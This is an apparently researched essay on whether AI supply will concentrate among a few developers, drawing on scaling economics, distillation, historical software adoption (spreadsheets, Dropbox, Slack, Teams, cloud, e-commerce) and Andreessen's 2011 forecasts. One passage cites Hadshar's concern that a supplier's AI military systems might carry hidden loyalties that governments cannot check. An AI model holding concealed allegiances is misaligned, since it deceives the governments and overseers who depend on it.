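Scale also improves the product, but with diminishing returns. In the February interview with Patel, Amodei described the returns to compute as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of performance. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be one such step behind, and its model would be more than a tenth as good. Amodei gave this as a reason Anthropic doesn't put everything into training, since after $50 billion a year each extra dollar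 buys much less.

Amodei estimated that the industry's compute was roughly tripling each year. If a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute also triples it each year, it reaches the leader's present level in about 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3). That is a long time in AI, and if compute were all that mattered, few companies could stay near the frontier. Distillation makes the lag much shorter. In his July statement, Amodei accepted that it could bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones, though he did not think it could put them ahead.

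Scaling laws concentrate control of AI only if customers will pay far more for a slightly better model. Some will, such as a bank defending itself against hackers who already have the best model, but a firm that wants its meeting notes summarised probably won't.

Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, adds that a model can serve the whole world from a few data centres, so distance does not protect local suppliers the way it protected local factories. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a catastrophe, which he considers unlikely, in which governments eager for growth give AI companies looser rules than everyone else. The companies use this to buy up other industries, starting with ones like energy and logistics, and become powerful enough to punish a country by cutting it off. Carvalho says this part of his argument depends on how easily others can catch up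 with the frontier.

A government set off the nearest thing to such a cut-off so far. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* reports that in 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use two of Anthropic's models. It adds that Anthropic then switched off one of them, Claude Fable 5, for every user in the world. The restriction was temporary, but Kahn reports that it helped prompt the British government to study what losing access to American models would cost. British firms would have had no say in the restriction even if they had been using AI as heavily as American firms.

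### How many frontier companies can make a profit

Amodei told Patel that he expects "three, maybe four" companies to supply frontier models, as in cloud computing, rather than a monopoly. Monopolies like Facebook's come from network effects, where each user makes the service more valuable to the others. High entry costs instead tend to leave a handful of firms. A newcomer to AI would need perhaps $100 billion and a great deal of expertise, and its entry would lower the profits it hoped to earn.

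He named the Cournot equilibrium, a model in which each company chooses how much to supply, taking its rivals' output as given. With n identical companies and a straight-line demand curve, each earns 4 / (n + 1)² of what a monopolist would earn. Suppose a monopolist would earn $100 billion a year before paying for training, and that staying at the frontier costs each company $15 billion a year in training.

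| Companies | Each one's profit before training | Each one's profit after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $85 billion |
| 2 | $44 billion | $29 billion |
| 3 | $25 billion | $10 billion |
| 4 | $16 billion | $1 billion |
| 5 | $11 billion | −$4 billion |

This market can support four companies, and a fifth would make them all lose money. If the market doubled and training still cost $15 billion, there would be room for six, but only four if training costs doubled as well. Amodei expects companies to keep spending around half of their compute on training, so training costs would grow with the market and the number of companies would stay small.

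The economic model assumes that companies can't drive prices down to running costs by undercutting each other. If customers thought all AI models were the same and every developer had spare capacity, competition between two companies might be enough to eliminate profits. Amodei replies that AI models differ more than cloud services do, even in the types of coding they are good at. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues instead that the best models are basically commodities and that free ones trail them by only a few months. Even if that is right, prices can stay high while computing power is scarce, because no company has the capacity to serve a rival's customers.

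Amodei gave the example of a model that costs $1 billion to train, brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. The model makes a $2 billion profit, but the company loses money that year because it is spending $10 billion on the next one. Amodei expects these losses to end when training budgets stop growing so fast. Patel objected that profits would still require perpetual progress, since a company can charge only for the difference between its model and the best alternative. In his view, a developer that stopped training would keep its margins for perhaps two months, until someone else had a better model.

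Amodei could also be underestimating network effects. If customers' use of a model helped its developer improve it, AI would have the same feedback loop that DuckDuckGo described in search, and a market of three or four companies might narrow to one.

### AI that builds AI

The argument for extreme concentration depends on AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. A small lead in capability could then become a large one even if the time lag between leader and follower never grows.

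Suppose two developers each improve their models by one unit a month, and the leader is six months, or six units, ahead. At a certain level of ability, the models triple the speed of research. The leader reaches that level first and gains 18 units in the six months before its rival gets there. Both then improve by three units a month. The rival is still six months behind, but the gap in ability has grown from six units to 18. If research kept accelerating, the gap would keep widening. An open model that is a close substitute today might therefore be a poor one later, even if it is still only a few months behind.

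In an August 2025 post, reproduced in New Savanna's *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025), Sacks argued that leading models were clustering around similar scores and overtaking one another, which shouldn't happen if one company is running away with the lead. That was a reasonable inference in 2025, when AI did much less of the research. A year later, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had used one of its models to cut its serving costs by 20 percent, and that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had designed a chip. Amodei and other industry figures had just asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Kimi's chip suggests that the leaders won't be the only ones using their models to improve AI, but it doesn't show that followers will benefit equally, since research also needs compute for experiments.

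Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, is more concerned with what the owners of such systems could do. Running Amazon, invading a country or staging a coup takes the cooperation of many people, some of whom will refuse. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that AI could remove this limit. It would also make it much easier to turn money into labour, because adding copies of an AI requires only compute. A billionaire who wants more staff today has to find people with the right skills, persuade them and organise them, and very large organisations become inefficient.

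Hadshar acknowledges that this would be dangerous only if access were unequal. If everyone could command a million workers, no one would gain much power over anyone else. But she expects the rich to have far more compute, and the leading developers to have better models than they sell, or at least to have them earlier than their customers. A government might then depend on a single supplier for its military systems and be unable to check them for hidden loyalties, because only that supplier's AI would be good enough to check them. If AI stopped improving, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, of a kind familiar from history.

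### Leaks, copies and a short period of profit

AI developers, however, find it hard to keep what they learn to themselves. Researchers change jobs and publish their work, and a rival that knows a method works can skip the failed attempts. Patel told Amodei that few technologies spread as fast as advances in AI algorithms. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, makes secrecy harder still, because a developer can't sell access to its model without producing answers that can help train a competitor's.

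Developers therefore have only a short period in which to earn back the cost of training. Shortform (2026), summarising the same podcast on which Baker appeared, puts Anthropic's lead over open rivals at roughly six months and says that its high prices depend on that lead. To recover $10 billion in training costs in six months, a developer would have to earn about $1.7 billion a month above running costs. If safety tests or export licences took up two of those months, it would have to earn $2.5 billion a month in the other four. The policy analyst Dean Ball makes this point about delay in an essay that Willison (2026) quotes, and adds that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve 100 approved companies.

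But copying can spread AI only so far, because followers who distil need chips and a leader to distil from. A leader could also keep its best model for its own use, leaving rivals nothing to copy. That makes sense only if using the model internally, for example to research its successor, is worth more than the lost sales.

Low profits don't guarantee many suppliers, because the weakest may go bankrupt or a government may intervene. Schneier on Security proposes that the United States nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them, which would put both under a single owner.

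### Who profits from an innovation

If models are easy to copy, the profits must go to someone other than their developers. The standard account of who gets them is the economist David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986). Inventors do well when patents, secrecy or the difficulty of the work keep imitators out, which economists call a strong appropriability regime. When the regime is weak, imitators arrive, the industry settles on a common design, and profits go to whoever owns the complementary assets, the other things needed to make and sell the product.

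Generic assets, such as an ordinary factory, are available to anyone and earn their owners little extra. Specialised assets are hard to obtain in time, and the inventor may have to accept their owners' terms. One of Teece's examples is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI invented and at first sold without competition. But hospitals needed training and servicing, and General Electric already had the sales and service network to provide them. EMI left the business within about a decade.

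Christian Catalini, an economist at MIT, applied this reasoning to AI during the August dispute. He considers appropriability weak because models are hard to protect and easy to learn from. He expects developers to keep high margins only while they are ahead, and raw AI to become cheap and metered, like electricity. Most of the value would go to the owners of whatever remains scarce, such as chips, distribution, private data and expert judgement. For example, a hospital that runs an open model and records which of the model's recommendations turned out right would own a record that no developer can download.

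His main parallel is with the American railways. In the 1870s the Pennsylvania Railroad was the world's largest freight carrier, and Standard Oil provided most of its oil traffic. When an affiliate of the railroad moved into refining, Standard Oil took its freight to rival lines. The railroad started a ruinous price war, lost, and sold the affiliate's assets to Standard Oil. Within months the railroad was paying Standard Oil 20 cents a barrel, even on crude it carried for Standard Oil's competitors. In 1890 the railways' private return was an estimated 3.5 percent, and their return to society an estimated 48 percent. Similarly, factories gained enormously from electric motors, while the companies that generated the power became regulated utilities.

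These cases support Catalini's claim that builders of infrastructure often lose the profits to others, but they are poor evidence that control spreads out. Standard Oil, which won the railway fight, was a notorious monopoly. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) also cites railways and oil as technologies that changed who could accumulate power. Electric utilities were often local monopolies whose prices regulators held down, which fits Amodei's case for rules better than Catalini's case for leaving the market alone.

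Catalini expects a crash in AI investment to leave cheap infrastructure behind, as railway bankruptcies left usable track. But track lasts for decades, while AI chips fall behind newer ones within several years, so cheap capacity from a crash might not stay useful for long. Buildings and power connections would last longer.

The parallel is weakest where AI can supply the complements itself. Railways couldn't refine oil and electricity couldn't design factories, but a sufficiently capable AI could write the application, run the sales campaign, handle support and do much of the expert work. AI developers are already moving into finance, health, law and design, as Catalini acknowledges. He thinks this will push their customers towards open models, because a law firm, for example, won't want to give its files to a company that is becoming a competitor.

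That answer works as long as the files matter. Some complements would stay scarce even with very capable AI, such as a hospital's licence, a chip factory or a patient's trust. Private data seem a less lasting advantage, since a better model may need fewer examples to learn a trade. If only one or two companies had an AI that could replace most complements, they could take over other industries, roughly as Carvalho fears. If many companies had it, the complements would become cheap for everyone. Amodei told Patel that AI able to build AI might make "the whole economy" a commodity at once, though he placed this far beyond his "country of geniuses". Such AI could therefore produce extreme concentration or almost none, depending on how far ahead the leader was when it arrived.

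### Slow adoption and control

How fast firms adopt AI affects how many suppliers they have to choose from. Suppose 10 percent of firms use a new kind of AI and its only supplier is six months ahead of its competitors. On the logistic curve described earlier, if adoption takes nine years to climb from 10 to 90 percent, only 2 to 3 percent of all firms adopt during those six months, and nearly all the remaining firms choose when there are several suppliers. If the climb takes one year, another 40 percent of all firms adopt while there is only one supplier.

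A supplier's early lead lasts only if its customers find it hard to leave. CO/AI advises firms to time how long it takes to switch their main workflow to a different model, and reports that the data company Databricks cut the average cost of a task by over 30 percent by moving work between models. Where switching is easy, the first supplier could lose its 40 percent within months. Switching is harder when the supplier also holds the firm's records and has connected its AI to every internal system.

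Slow adoption also hurts suppliers, some more than others. Developers have to reserve compute far in advance, and if customers then spend a year on legal review, the period in which a model earns high margins can end before they buy. Google can cover the shortfall with its profits from search, but a company that depends on AI sales and has borrowed to pay for its compute may not be able to. Delay therefore gives followers time to catch up but may also bankrupt some of them.

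Among the firms that buy AI, costly integration favours the large ones. If connecting AI to a firm's systems costs $1 million and cuts its running costs by 2 percent, a firm that spends $500 million a year recovers the money in about five weeks, while one that spends $5 million needs ten years. But Amodei says start-ups adopt AI months earlier than large firms. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the product. A programming tool needs little integration, so small firms can adopt it first. An AI that processes insurance claims needs a lot, and slow adoption there could leave large insurers further ahead even if dozens of companies sell the AI.

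### What would distinguish the two sides

The price that customers pay for the best closed models is a more informative measure of whether the leaders are pulling away than the number of months by which open models lag. If progress speeds up, the same lag in months could represent a larger gap in capability. If the leaders are pulling away, customers should pay a growing premium over the cost of running an open model on the same task. If models are becoming commodities, the premium on each new model should be smaller and disappear sooner after release.

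Amodei's forecast of three or four companies would be wrong if new developers kept reaching the frontier despite rising training costs, or if one company's lead grew with each generation of models. His claim about open weights implies that when customers move to open models, profits move to the owners of chips and data centres. Catalini agrees that this may happen while chips are scarce, but expects high prices to attract new capacity. A few years of data on AI chip rental prices, adjusted for performance, should show whether they do.

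One could test the argument about complements by measuring how the money that final customers spend on, say, AI legal work is divided among the model developer, the cloud company, the chip designer and the law firm. On Catalini's account, the developer's share should fall as open models improve. If it rose instead, because developers were selling legal work directly and winning clients without the law firms' records, the railway parallel would fail on its most important point.

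## How earlier software spread through organisations

Business software has entered organisations by two main routes. In bottom-up adoption, individuals or small teams start using a product before their organisation buys it. In an enterprise sale, the supplier negotiates with the organisation, whose lawyers, security staff and budget holders approve the purchase before most employees see the product. Bottom-up adoption avoids many of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow the spread of AI, so its history gives some idea of how much those obstacles matter.

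### Bottom-up adoption

The spreadsheet is the classic example. In the late 1970s, large companies did most of their computing in a central department, and a manager who wanted a new sales forecast had to wait for its programmers. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, went on sale in 1979 for about $100. It ran on the Apple II, which cost a few thousand dollars with a screen and disk drive, so a department head could often buy both from the department's budget. Managers could then change one price and watch the whole forecast update, and colleagues who saw this wanted the same. The central department usually became involved later, when people wanted to load company records onto their own machines.

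Even with such an easy start, computers took decades to reach most workers. Using Census Bureau surveys, the economist Alan Krueger found that 24.6 percent of American workers used a computer at work in 1984 and 37.4 percent in 1989. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share at 55.5 percent in October 2003. These surveys count anyone who used a computer on the job, however briefly. They also include people whose employers installed computers from the top down, so bottom-up buying alone would have produced a slower rise.

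Internet software let workers start without even a small purchase. Dropbox, which syncs files across devices, let anyone open a free account in minutes. A worker would store some files there and share a folder with colleagues, who opened accounts to see it. Some users paid for more space, and eventually the team might buy a joint plan. In its March 2018 prospectus, Dropbox reported that over 90 percent of its revenue came from people who bought a subscription through its app or website. In 2017, more than 40 percent of its new business teams included someone already paying for an individual plan.

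Slack, a messaging service for teams, spread in much the same way after its launch in 2014. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2019), ordinary employees were typically the first in an organisation to use it, and most growth came from word of mouth. Atlassian, which makes tools for software teams, offered free trials and low prices online. In a 2015 draft filing, it argued that employees often hadn't used centrally purchased software because the buyers were too far removed from the users.

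All three companies had far more users than customers:

| Company | What it counted | Total | Paying | Share paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian, 2015 | Organisations | 440,000 | 48,000 | 11% |
| Dropbox, 2018 | Registered users | 500 million | 11 million | 2% |
| Slack, 2019 | Organisations with three or more users | 600,000 | 88,000 | 15% |

Dropbox's percentage is not comparable with the other two, since a single paying organisation may have thousands of users. Atlassian's count of paying customers also excluded anyone who spent $10 a month or less.

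Dropbox spread through bottom-up adoption, while its rival Box sold file storage to big companies through a traditional sales force. Stratechery's *The Dropbox Comp*, an analysis of Dropbox's prospectus, puts Box at 57 million registered accounts, of which 17 percent were paid. Box therefore had nearly 10 million paid accounts, close to Dropbox's 11 million, although Dropbox had almost nine times as many users.

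### The enterprise sale

Some software is useless to one person. An enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, such as those made by the German company SAP, keeps a firm's orders, stock, accounts and payroll in a single set of records. A warehouse clerk can't try one out alone, because it works only if the sales and accounts departments use it too. The supplier therefore has to sell to the whole organisation, usually in four stages:

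1. *Procurement.* A committee writes down what the firm needs, compares suppliers and negotiates a contract. For a large system this commonly takes six months or more.
2. *Security and legal review.* Specialists check where the data will sit, who can see it and who pays if something goes wrong. This takes weeks or months and often overlaps with procurement.
3. *Integration.* Engineers move old records into the new system, connect it to the firm's other software and adapt it to the firm's procedures, or the procedures to it. At large firms this often takes about a year.
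4. *Rollout.* The firm trains its staff and switches over, often one site at a time, which can take another year.

In the late 1990s, the American confectioner Hershey rushed to replace its old systems with SAP's software and two other packages. The recommended schedule was four years, but Hershey chose 30 months because it wanted to finish before 2000, when many old programs were liable to misread dates. It switched over in July 1999, as orders for Halloween were arriving. CIO magazine later reported that Hershey failed to deliver about $100 million of sweets that autumn, most of which it had in stock. The software worked at other companies, but Hershey had left too little time for testing and for its staff to learn the new procedures.

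Salesforce, which started in 1999, made the third stage much shorter. It ran its software for managing customer records on its own servers and rented it out through a web browser, so a sales team could start with a few subscriptions and without installing anything. But Salesforce still had to persuade people to use it, and it spent more than half of its revenue on marketing and sales in the years around its 2004 stock-market listing.

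Faster integration can shorten adoption only so much because the other stages still take time, as with faster scan reading in radiology. If procurement and review together take eight months, integration takes eight and rollout takes eight, instant integration would cut the total from 24 months to 16.

### Where bottom-up adoption stops

Slack began hiring a direct sales force in 2016, two years after its launch. By January 2019, 575 of its 88,000 paying customers were each spending over $100,000 a year, and together they accounted for about 40 percent of revenue. These large customers paid an average of roughly $280,000 each and the others $2,700, based on the year's revenue and the number of customers at year-end. The number of large customers had more than quadrupled in two years, while the total had grown about 2.4-fold.

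These large customers took longer to win. Slack told investors that selling its standard plans took anywhere from a day to several months, while selling Enterprise Grid, its version for large organisations, typically took several months. Slack spent 58 percent of its revenue on sales and marketing in the year to January 2019. It had started without salespeople, but by then its costs were much like those of Salesforce at a similar stage.

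Once many teams use a product, a large organisation has reason to manage it centrally. Somebody has to close the accounts of people who leave, keep records for auditors and agree what happens after a data breach. The finance department may notice that 40 teams are paying separately. A company-wide contract solves these problems, but it needs the approvals that the first teams avoided. Bottom-up adoption therefore postpones much of the friction, although by then the buyer knows that employees want the product.

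Atlassian went without a traditional sales force for much longer. Fortune (2015) reported that it spent nearly $68 million on sales and marketing, about 21 percent of its $320 million in revenue, and made a profit. Its early customers were mostly software developers, who could judge and install a tool without much help. A decade later, it too was changing how it sold. In a letter, Atlassian welcomed a new chief revenue officer, Brian Duffy, and promised further changes in how it sold to its largest customers. In *Atlassian at William Blair Conference*, an analyst describes the company as adding top-down sales to its bottom-up growth, and Duffy says it now does both.

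Published customer counts may not show how far a product has spread inside an organisation. Slack listed more than 65 of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, as paying customers. But a customer needed only three paid users, and Slack could count a single business unit as an organisation. A company with 100,000 employees could therefore appear on the list even if only one design team had subscribed. Users at paying customers spent more than 90 minutes actively using Slack on a typical working day, but this figure doesn't show how many of their colleagues still relied on email.

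### Slack and Microsoft Teams

Microsoft launched Teams, a workplace messaging service, in 2017 and included it in Office 365, the subscription through which companies already bought Word, Excel and email. An organisation that paid for Office could adopt Teams without a new contract, supplier or additional budget. Teams should have overtaken Slack if this existing sales channel mattered more than employees' preferences; otherwise, Slack should have kept its lead.

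Microsoft Teams quickly overtook Slack. Slack had reported 10 million daily users in early 2019, and that July Microsoft claimed 13 million for Teams. By April 2020, in the first weeks of the pandemic, Microsoft reported 75 million. Slack had warned investors that customers might prefer to buy from existing suppliers "regardless of product performance or features", and that larger rivals could bundle products or sell them at a loss. In December 2020 Slack agreed to sell itself to Salesforce for about $27.7 billion.

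The comparison has some flaws. CIO Dive, a trade publication, pointed out that companies with a contract for Teams did not necessarily use it, because it came with the Office package, and quoted an analyst who doubted that Microsoft's numbers could be reconciled with Slack's. Microsoft's daily figures do measure use, but they may still not be comparable with Slack's. Teams was also a video-meeting service, which became much more important in 2020, so some of its growth had nothing to do with how Microsoft sold it. Slack also kept growing. Building Slack's *Going Public*, a history by company insiders, describes Slack as holding its own against Microsoft in 2019 "for the time being", and its revenue more than doubled over the next two years, to about $900 million.

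Microsoft evidently won most of the users for Teams through its existing sales channel, though Slack was well liked and kept a large business. This is weak evidence against the overwhelming-force thesis, because Slack may have been more pleasant to use than Teams but wasn't ten times better, and Teams was free to Office customers.

Workplace messaging is more informative about who controls software once it has spread. It became nearly universal in large companies, and the main supplier was Microsoft, which they already depended on. Slack complained to the European Commission in July 2020 about Microsoft bundling Teams with Office. In September 2025 the Commission accepted Microsoft's promise to sell Office without Teams at a lower price. Microsoft had reported 320 million monthly Teams users two years earlier.

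### How long adoption took

Comparisons between countries give the longest lags. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lags shortened over time, to roughly 15 years for personal computers and less than 10 for the internet. Comin and Hobijn mostly inferred arrival dates from the shape of each country's later usage curve. Their average, like the 41-year average, covers only a technology's first arrival in a country.

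Cloud computing is a better guide to the spread of software among firms. Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet in 2006. In surveys by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 19 percent of enterprises with at least ten workers said they paid for cloud services in 2014, and 45.2 percent said so in 2023. If that growth followed a logistic curve, adoption would take about 31 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, close to the slower of the two paths in the earlier example.

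Larger firms were more likely to adopt cloud computing. In 2023, 77.6 percent of large EU enterprises bought cloud services, compared with 59 percent of medium-sized ones and 41.7 percent of small ones. Small firms lagged even though cloud computing was expected to help them most, by sparing them the cost of buying servers. They often have no one whose job is to move their systems, and many have little to move. The survey behind these figures counts a firm that only rents its email the same way as one that runs its whole business on rented servers, so it measures how many firms use the cloud but gives little indication of how heavily they use it.

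Online shopping has the best long record, because the US Census Bureau has published its share of retail sales every quarter since the end of 1999. In FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), the version of the series kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the share rises from 0.6 percent in the last quarter of 1999 to 16.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026. On a logistic curve, the ratio of online to offline sales would grow by the same percentage every year. Its growth has slowed instead:

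| Period | Online share at start | Online share at end | Annual growth in the ratio of online to offline sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1999 to late 2009 | 0.6% | 4.1% | 22% |
| Late 2009 to late 2019 | 4.1% | 11.2% | 11% |
| Late 2019 to early 2026 | 11.2% | 16.9% | 8% |

A logistic curve fitted to the first decade would have put online sales at about half of all retail sales by early 2026, but the actual share was a third of that. Books and electronics moved online early, but petrol, cars and fresh food have been much harder to sell online.

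The pandemic was something like an experiment, because it closed many shops and made millions of people try shopping online. The online share jumped from 11.9 percent to 16.3 percent in a single quarter of 2020, fell to 14.2 percent by the spring of 2022, and did not return to 16.3 percent until 2025. Before the pandemic it had been rising by about one percentage point a year. At that rate it would have reached about 17.5 percent by early 2026, slightly above the actual share. Forcing people to try online shopping seems to have had little lasting effect on its share, which suggests that unfamiliarity was no longer the main obstacle.

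The Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) puts the online share of US retail sales at 17.1 percent for the second quarter. PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) reports nearly 18 percent for the third. Over the year, online sales rose 10.4 percent and all retail sales rose 5.6 percent. Those growth rates imply a share of about 17 percent a year earlier, but the older version of the series showed 16.4 percent. The Bureau revised its estimates in November, so much of the apparent jump probably comes from the revision.

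The Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) counts a sale as online if the buyer places the order or agrees the price over the internet, even if payment happens elsewhere. The figures leave out restaurants, travel, event tickets and sellers without employees. Travel agents lost much of their business to websites, so the online share of some categories of consumer spending must be higher than the retail figure suggests.

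The series also combines new and old companies, so a sale through Walmart's website counts the same as one through Amazon's. In *Death of Software. Nah*, published in Hardcore Software, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky recalls technology conferences where the audience assumed that Amazon would finish Walmart off. Both are now enormous, and Walmart survived by selling online and using its stores to fill the orders. Sinofsky argues that people who predicted total disruption of computing, retail and media were mostly wrong about how long it would take, which in retail has been an entire career. He picks cases with famous survivors, although he also lists failures such as Lotus and Sun. Retail has had many failures too, including Borders and Toys "R" Us. Incumbents could evidently survive by adopting the technology, as Amodei's account of competition would predict, but the pressure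 took decades to build.

### What happened to concentration

Spreadsheets became steadily more common, while one company at a time dominated the market. VisiCalc lost its lead to Lotus 1-2-3 soon after 1983, and Lotus lost to Microsoft's Excel in the 1990s. Each change came with a new kind of computer or operating system. Excel then became part of Office, and no rival has displaced it since. The early changes of leader were therefore weak evidence that the market would stay open.

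Cloud computing developed differently. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon's share of world spending on cloud infrastructure fell from 33 percent in early 2018 to 30 percent by mid-2025, while Microsoft's rose from 13 to 20 percent and Google's from 6 to 13 percent. Their combined share rose from 52 to 63 percent, and their contribution to the concentration index from about 1,290 points to 1,470. Because the other suppliers are all much smaller, the world market stayed below the American threshold of 1,800.

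National markets can be more concentrated. In its 2025 investigation of cloud services, the CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of UK spending. Those two shares alone add at least 1,800 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The CMA also found that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched supplier in a year. Amodei used the cloud market as the basis for his forecast that AI will have a few large suppliers, and so far the cloud has fitted that pattern. Microsoft and Google entered years after Amazon and closed much of the gap, but both were already among the world's richest companies.

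Software may also have concentrated the industries that use it. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor and four co-authors measured the four largest firms' share of sales in each American industry. Between 1982 and 2012 the average share rose from 38 to 43 percent in manufacturing and from 15 to 30 percent in retail. Concentration rose more in industries where technology was advancing faster. They suggest that markets had come to favour the most productive firms more, partly because customers could compare prices more easily. Online shopping can't explain much of the change in retail, as it was still under 6 percent of sales in 2012, but large chains had by then long used computers to manage stock and deliveries.

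The economist James Bessen tested the link between software and industry concentration more directly. His *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (2020) measures how much software firms build for themselves by the share of an industry's employees who develop software. Bessen found that this proprietary software accounted for most of the rise in concentration, and that the four largest firms in each industry gained the most from it. A large retailer, for example, can spread the cost of a custom logistics system over thousands of shops, and its smaller rivals can't buy the same system.

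Other economists dispute the cause. Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon argue that European firms had access to the same technology but concentration did not rise similarly in Europe, and they blame weaker competition policy in the United States. Researchers at the OECD, using different data, found that concentration had risen in Europe too, which undercuts that comparison. Economists also disagree about what the national figures mean. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and co-authors found that concentration often fell locally while it rose nationally. When a chain opens a shop in a new town, its national share grows, but the town's shoppers may have one more shop to choose from.

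If Bessen is right, AI will concentrate an industry more when its largest firms build their own systems around it than when every firm rents the same system. But if AI makes custom software very cheap to write, small firms could have systems that previously only their largest rivals could afford.

### Governments, firms and individuals

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that AI is spreading in the opposite order to earlier computing. Computers went from governments to large companies, then to small ones and finally to individuals, whereas individuals took up AI first and large organisations are following. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the same argument in an April 2025 essay. *How Marc Andreessen Actually Uses AI* (Andreessen and Halperin, November 2025) discusses why small bakeries were ahead of Fortune 500 companies in adopting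 AI.

Andreessen is right that computers first reached large institutions and only later individuals. The US Census Bureau received one of the first commercial computers in 1951, while individuals had to wait until the late 1970s. But the order was already starting to change with the spreadsheet, and by the time of Dropbox, employees commonly used a product before their employer did. AI continues this pattern, which is at least 40 years old.

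The cost of the smallest purchase explains most of this. A computer in 1951 cost around a million dollars, so only a government or a very large company could buy one, whereas anyone can start using a chatbot for free. A bakery owner chooses, pays for and uses the software, so no one else needs to approve it. The cloud figures show larger firms ahead because moving a firm's systems takes specialists. They also leave out most bakeries, since the survey only covers firms with at least ten workers. Small firms could easily be ahead in casual use of chatbots while large ones are ahead in connecting AI to their records.

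Adopting AI first also doesn't mean using it heavily. According to the summary of the same interview, half a billion people have access to the best AI on their phones, but most of them use it to write emails. The order of adoption doesn't affect who controls the supply either. The spread of personal computers reduced the power of IBM, which had dominated large computers, because other companies could make compatible machines. A person who uses a chatbot on a phone still depends on its supplier, because the model runs in the supplier's data centre. If developers reserved their most capable models for governments and a few approved companies, the old order of adoption, with individuals last, would return for the AI that mattered most.

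### Differences between AI and earlier software

Dropbox could survive with only 2 percent of its users paying because storing a few files for a free user costs very little. AI models need computing power for every answer. If 2 percent of users pay $20 a month, a supplier earns $40 a month from every 100 users. If each user costs 10 cents a month to serve, the total cost is $10 and the free accounts are cheap advertising. If each costs $1, the supplier spends $100 and loses $60, and it would need 5 percent of users to pay just to cover its computing. It could show advertisements or give free users a weaker model, but then people would be trying something worse than the product they were being asked to buy. Companies that can fund free AI from another business can most easily offer it to everyone, so the bottom-up route may favour large incumbents more than it did in Dropbox's time.

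AI may also reach the limits of bottom-up adoption sooner. One employee can get a lot out of a chatbot by pasting text into it. An AI that settles invoices or answers customers needs access to the company's records and permission to act on them, and an employee usually has no right to grant either. Such a system is more like Hershey's software than Slack, even if the same developer also supplies the chatbot.

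The companies described here are a biased sample of bottom-up products. Dropbox, Slack and Atlassian published detailed figures because they grew large enough to go public. Hundreds of similar products spread to a few teams and disappeared, so the filings are useful for studying how bottom-up adoption works when it succeeds, but not for estimating how often it succeeds.

These cases are also a poor guide to what happens when software can do most of a job. A company that adopted Slack still needed nearly all of its staff, so its rivals could keep using email for years without having much higher costs. Messaging and file storage were always a small part of the cost of running a law firm or an insurer. If AI halved such a firm's costs, its competitors would be under far more pressure than any of these products created, and they might not have 20 years to respond.

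## Attempts to hold software back, and how they ended

Nobody lobbied to ban the spreadsheet or Slack. The overwhelming-force thesis makes the bolder claim that even organised opponents of software, such as a licensed trade, a union or a regulator, will lose. Past attempts to hold software back have ended in four ways. Some failed, and the software spread about as fast as it would have without opposition. Some delayed its spread by years. Others changed the product, which then spread on terms the opponents had won. And some have held, so suppliers either follow the opponents' rules or stay out of the market.

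### Andreessen's forecast from 2011

In the summer of 2011, when many investors feared another technology bubble, Andreessen (2011) argued in *Why Software Is Eating the World* that software companies were about to take over large parts of the economy. He expected disruption in many more industries within ten years, mostly by new Silicon Valley companies. His main reason was that the cost of running a basic internet application had fallen from about $150,000 a month in 2000 to $1,500 in Amazon's cloud by 2011, so a start-up could reach customers everywhere without building much first. He also expected at least five billion people to own smartphones by 2021, but the industry association GSMA counted about 4.3 billion in 2023.

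The essay names enough industries and companies to score:

| Industry | Claim in 2011 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Amazon replaces shops like Borders | Borders closed that year, though print still outsells e-books | Right |
| Video | Netflix beats Blockbuster and threatens cable | Netflix became one of the largest entertainment companies | Right |
| Music | Labels exist only to supply software companies | Streaming took over, but the labels kept most of the money | Half right |
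| Photography | Shutterfly, Snapfish and Flickr succeed Kodak | Kodak went bankrupt in 2012, and phones and social networks took its place | Half right |
| Games | Zynga and Rovio outgrow Nintendo and Electronic Arts | Older games companies bought both, and Nintendo sold over 150 million Switch consoles | Wrong |
| Phone calls | Skype is the company to watch | Microsoft closed Skype in 2025, and AT&T and Verizon still lead | Wrong |
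| Recruiting | LinkedIn could take over the industry | LinkedIn became the standard place for professional CVs | Mostly right |
| Business software | Oracle and Microsoft risk irrelevance | Both became far larger | Wrong |
| Oil and gas | Software mainly helps incumbents | It did | Right |
| Health care and education | Next for fundamental change | Mostly the same hospitals and schools | Wrong |

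The essay's successful predictions are less impressive than they look, because Blockbuster had filed for bankruptcy in 2010 and Borders had filed six months before the essay appeared. The forecasts for health care and education, which most clearly concerned changes that hadn't started yet, were the least accurate. Andreessen disclosed that his firm had invested in Groupon, Skype, Zynga and Foursquare, and that he personally had a stake in LinkedIn. These investments may explain some of the winners he picked.

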